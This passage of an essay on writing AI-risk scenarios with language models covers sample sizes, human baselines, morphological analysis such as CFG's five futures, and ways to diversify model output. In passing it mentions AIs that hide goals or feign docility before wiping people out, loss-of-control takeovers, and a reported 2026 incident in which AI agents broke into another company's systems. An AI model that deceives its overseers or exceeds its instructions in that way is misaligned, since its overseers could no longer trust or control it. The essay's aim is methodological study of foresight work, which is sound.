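Here p is the true share, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The team doesn't know p in advance, so it uses 0.5, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96.

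A comparison between two prompts is less precise, because both shares are uncertain. Suppose the raters find a hidden-goal storyline in 30 of 96 scenarios without the cue word and 54 of 96 with it. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the cue word's real effect is probably between 11 and 39 points. To guarantee a margin of 10 points or less, the team would need about 192 scenarios per prompt. A sample of 96 gives a more precise estimate for rare ideas. If none of the 96 scenarios contains a treacherous turn, the true share is probably below about 3%.

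These margins apply only to the exact wording tested. A team that wants to know about cue words in general should write several matched sets and check that the effect appears in most of them. Most of the work is reading. At five minutes per scenario, two raters who each read all 288 scenarios would need 48 hours in total.

### Why people should answer the same prompts

Suppose 60% of a model's scenarios contain an AI with a hidden goal. If people given the same prompt include one in 55% of their scenarios, most of the echo comes from the prompt's wording or from ideas that people and models share. If people include one in only 15%, much of the echo comes from the model.

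Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, made this kind of comparison with a different theme. She asked 250 American crowdworkers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue a story in which a human creates an artificial human and someone falls in love with it. The plot comes from the ancient myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue. Both the people and the models made the creator a scientist or inventor instead of a sculptor, so a study of models alone might have wrongly treated this change as specific to them. But only the people added themes such as loneliness (25 stories) and grief (11 stories).

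Her human stories date from June 2019, before crowdworkers had access to chatbots. A team that recruits writers online today may receive some model-written text, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. Supervised writing sessions would reduce this problem. LessWrong readers and hospital managers would also give very different baselines, so the best comparison is with the people who would otherwise write the team's scenarios.

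Raters can read human and model texts shuffled together. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023), 42 experts rated one-sentence scenarios without knowing the source, and they rated the human ones as the least human-like. Longer texts might be easier to tell apart.

### Fixing the main variables before writing

If the test shows a strong echo, the team can change how it produces scenarios, but changing a detail such as the date may achieve little. When Kozachek asked GPT-4 about ecology in Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050, it described renewable hydrogen in similar terms for all three years, as an energy carrier that had become "mainstream", "vital" or "versatile and reliable".

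A stronger method is to decide the main features of each scenario before the model writes any of it. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model name the decisions that will shape a text, such as a story's setting and main character. The model lists several options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model repeats this for each remaining decision, listing options that fit the choices already made, and then writes the text.

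With Claude Opus 4.8, this method gave creative writing a diversity score of 10.1, on a measure much like the effective number of causes. When the model picked from its own lists without the dice, the score fell to 6.8. In a similar test on open-ended chat, the model's choices clustered around the middle of each list.

For AI scenarios, the decisions could include who controls the systems, how many there are and what goes wrong. Geng and colleagues did not test whether their method spreads scenarios across different accounts of AI risk. The method's weakness is that the model writes the options, and if they all come from the canon, a roll of the dice can only land on a canon idea. People can avoid this by writing the options for the most important decisions themselves.

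A team can also have a computer work through the combinations. Workshops often pick the two most uncertain factors and combine them into four scenarios, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026). The paper describes a program that instead starts from a set of possible events and searches for every outcome that a limited number of them can produce. Six countries form 15 pairs that could go to war, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. Starting from the situation in January 2021 and allowing five events, the program returned eight scenarios, which included all three wars that broke out among these countries by January 2026.

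The researchers wrote the program's rules after those wars had begun, so this is a weak test of foresight. A similar exercise on the Suez Canal included the 2021 blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The program can find combinations of events that nobody thought of, but only if the individual events have been included.

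### A worked case: five futures from nine variables

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used morphological analysis to build scenarios for policymakers. This method involves listing the key variables, giving each a few possible values and examining the combinations. CFG's *The future of AI*, from July 2025, describes five futures built this way, each with two endings.

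CFG began with 25 variables and kept the nine it judged most relevant to decisions and least dependent on one another. Each had to be a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether a reliable way to align AI exists, whether one developer is a year ahead, or whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed on binding limits. The answers can be combined in 2⁹, or 512, ways. CFG discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and then revised those with outside experts.

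| Future | What happens | One of its two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls and AI settles into narrow uses | A bright winter |
| Big AI | A few companies supply capable AI agents and gain great market power | Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A major incident slows development and leads to international limits | Unstable pause |
| Arms race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | Hot war |
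| Take-off | AI speeds up AI research and reaches superintelligence | Loss of control |

The set is far more varied than the answers to Kauk's question about causes. Power-seeking AI is central to only one of the ten endings, and in Plateau the intelligence explosion never happens. CFG gave no probabilities, so the equal space given to each future doesn't indicate how likely it is.

The canon could still influence CFG's scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among about 20 outside experts whom CFG consulted. CFG also drew inspiration from an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for most years. These links don't show that the canon controlled the scenarios. Other experts came from organisations such as RAND and the Tony Blair Institute, and expert feedback widened the set of scenarios. CFG had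 assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but it added a second ending with lasting rivalry after experts suggested that countries might act more cautiously.

The filtering may have mattered more than the contacts. CFG's examples of combinations to discard include an arms race without automated AI research, and a lack of reliable alignment without such research, because CFG considered misalignment a smaller concern in that case. Applied strictly, these two rules remove 192 of the 512 combinations, all without automated research, which raises the share with automated research from half to 80%. CFG's later grouping restored some balance, since two of the five futures have gradual progress. But a rule that sounds like common sense can introduce an assumption from the canon, in this case that AI becomes dangerous mainly by improving itself.

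CFG dropped job losses from its list of variables because it saw them as a consequence of more basic ones, and none of its 25 variables covers discrimination or surveillance. A team could apply the method flawlessly and still never produce a scenario about a welfare agency that wrongly accuses poor families of fraud.

### Five worlds sorted by outcome

The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, also offer five futures without probabilities, but they sort them by how things turn out:

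- **AI-Fizzle:** progress soon runs out of steam.
- **Futurama:** AI remains a tool and does far more good than harm.
- **AI-Dystopia:** the technology is similar to Futurama's, but it brings surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite.
- **Singularia:** self-improving AIs treat people kindly and give them abundance.
- **Paperclipalypse:** self-improving AIs wipe people out, after pretending to be docile tools if they need time to prepare.

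This scheme can include some of the social harms that CFG's variables miss. It also separates the technology from its effects. Aaronson and Barak note that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. But it helps a writer less with the plot, because it doesn't set out the decisions that lead to one world rather than another. CFG's scenarios proceed in stages from 2025, and each splits into two endings at some turning point.

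Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extreme cases for their five worlds. Avin warns that such extremes can take up all the attention, a problem he calls the "half pipe of doom", borrowing the biologist Drew Endy's term. One commenter on the five worlds wanted a future that changes quickly in both good and bad ways.

The name Paperclipalypse also led to a dispute. Yudkowsky commented that the danger doesn't require a single strange goal, because an AI with thousands of small desires could also leave no room for people. Barak replied that the post had called the single goal only the "canonical" picture. If a scenario team puts the name in a prompt, the model will probably write the canonical picture, with paperclips. Describing the mechanism instead would leave the model freer to write something else.

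### Giving each scenario its own risk framing

Variables describe the world of a scenario but may not specify where the harm comes from. A team can specify this by assigning each scenario a different risk framing, such as misuse or gradual disempowerment.

Barnett and colleagues found that such assignments need to be specific. They asked GPT-4 for ten scenarios on each of ten broad themes about AI and the news media. Under "well-being", nine of the ten scenarios dealt with mental harm and none with physical harm. When the researchers instead named 50 specific harms one at a time, GPT-4 produced acceptable scenarios for 39.

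The remedy failed in the other 11. Scenarios meant to be about accountability or explainability tended to become stories about fake news or biased and inaccurate reporting. AI-risk scenarios could drift towards the canon. For example, a story about a minister who uses AI to punish opponents might end with the AI having manipulated the minister all along. Writers can prevent this by stating in the prompt that the system does what the minister asks and has no aims of its own. Someone should still check every scenario against its assigned framing, as Barnett and colleagues did.

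### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A team can also ask a model for five scenarios at once, with a probability for each, or ask only for scenarios with a probability below 10%. Zhang and colleagues, who developed this technique, report that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary requests did.

The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with asking for as many answers as possible. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct answers when asked for up to 100, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists often worked better, perhaps because they tuned the length of the lists and collected more answers in total.

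The technique aims to restore the variety of the pretraining text, but if most of the text that resembles a request comes from the canon, this brings the canon back. It should work best when later training has made the canon's storyline dominant, and worst when the request itself is full of cue words. When a model writes "0.08" beside a takeover, it is estimating how typical that answer is, but readers can mistake the number for the chance that a takeover will happen.

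### Supplying other source texts

Scenario writers can also change what a model draws on by adding documents to the prompt, such as court judgments, accident reports or interviews with claimants. This is similar to fine-tuning on news, which led models to include harms that ordinary models had left out, but it takes fewer resources.

The foresight researchers Draeger and Bevolo propose giving the model extensive sources before asking for ideas, then having people sort and question the results, but they have not tested the process. The best evidence comes from research on product ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that giving a model varied, relevant starting material widened the range of its ideas as effectively as having people guide it towards particular problems. Repeatedly asking it to refine the ideas made them converge on supposedly novel features such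 as scents.

If every scenario starts from the same pack of documents, the team may only replace one echo with another, so each scenario needs its own pack. Adding more techniques may not help. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from simply combining prompts for diversity with automatic document retrieval.

### Having people draft first

People can also write their own outlines before they see the model's. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write at least three ideas first. Those who began alone had ideas less similar to the model's, scoring 0.65 on a similarity measure against 0.90 for the others. They also produced more ideas on average, 5.6 against 3.9, though that difference could be due to chance.

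Drafting first did not make each person's ideas significantly more varied. It protects people from the model's influence but doesn't give them new ideas, and a team of AI-safety researchers might well repeat the AI-risk community's usual ideas without a model's help. The choice of who drafts is therefore as important as when they do it. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of scenarios about AI in the news media, found that different groups of stakeholders foresaw different kinds of harm.

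The model can still help at this stage by asking questions. In the experiments reported in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after a model asked them questions. In one experiment, though, a model that made suggestions narrowed the range of ideas.

### The opposite error

Banning a strong echo, by telling the model to leave out deceptive AIs, takeovers and intelligence explosions, would lower the share of echoes in the test but could make the scenarios less useful. In early 2026, a rule that AI systems never exceed their instructions would have excluded anything like the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Banning words such as "paperclip" would do less damage, but it would also help less, because the scenarios would still feature the single agent with a fixed goal under another name.

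Scenario planners have good reason to keep futures that sound far-fetched, even unlikely ones. Abdelwahed and colleagues recall that in the early 1970s Shell's planners considered a future in which oil-producing states restricted supply, alongside one in which growth continued. When the embargo came in 1973, the company's leaders had already thought it through. A scenario's resemblance to a famous story is not evidence that it can't happen.

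Limiting the number of takeover scenarios is safer than banning them. In a set of ten, one or two could be about loss of control. The team should examine their premises as closely as the others', including who gave the AI its goal, what the AI gains by hiding that goal, and why nobody switches it off in time. If the model doesn't produce a good answer to the last question, the team can ask for a better plot before concluding that the danger is unreal.
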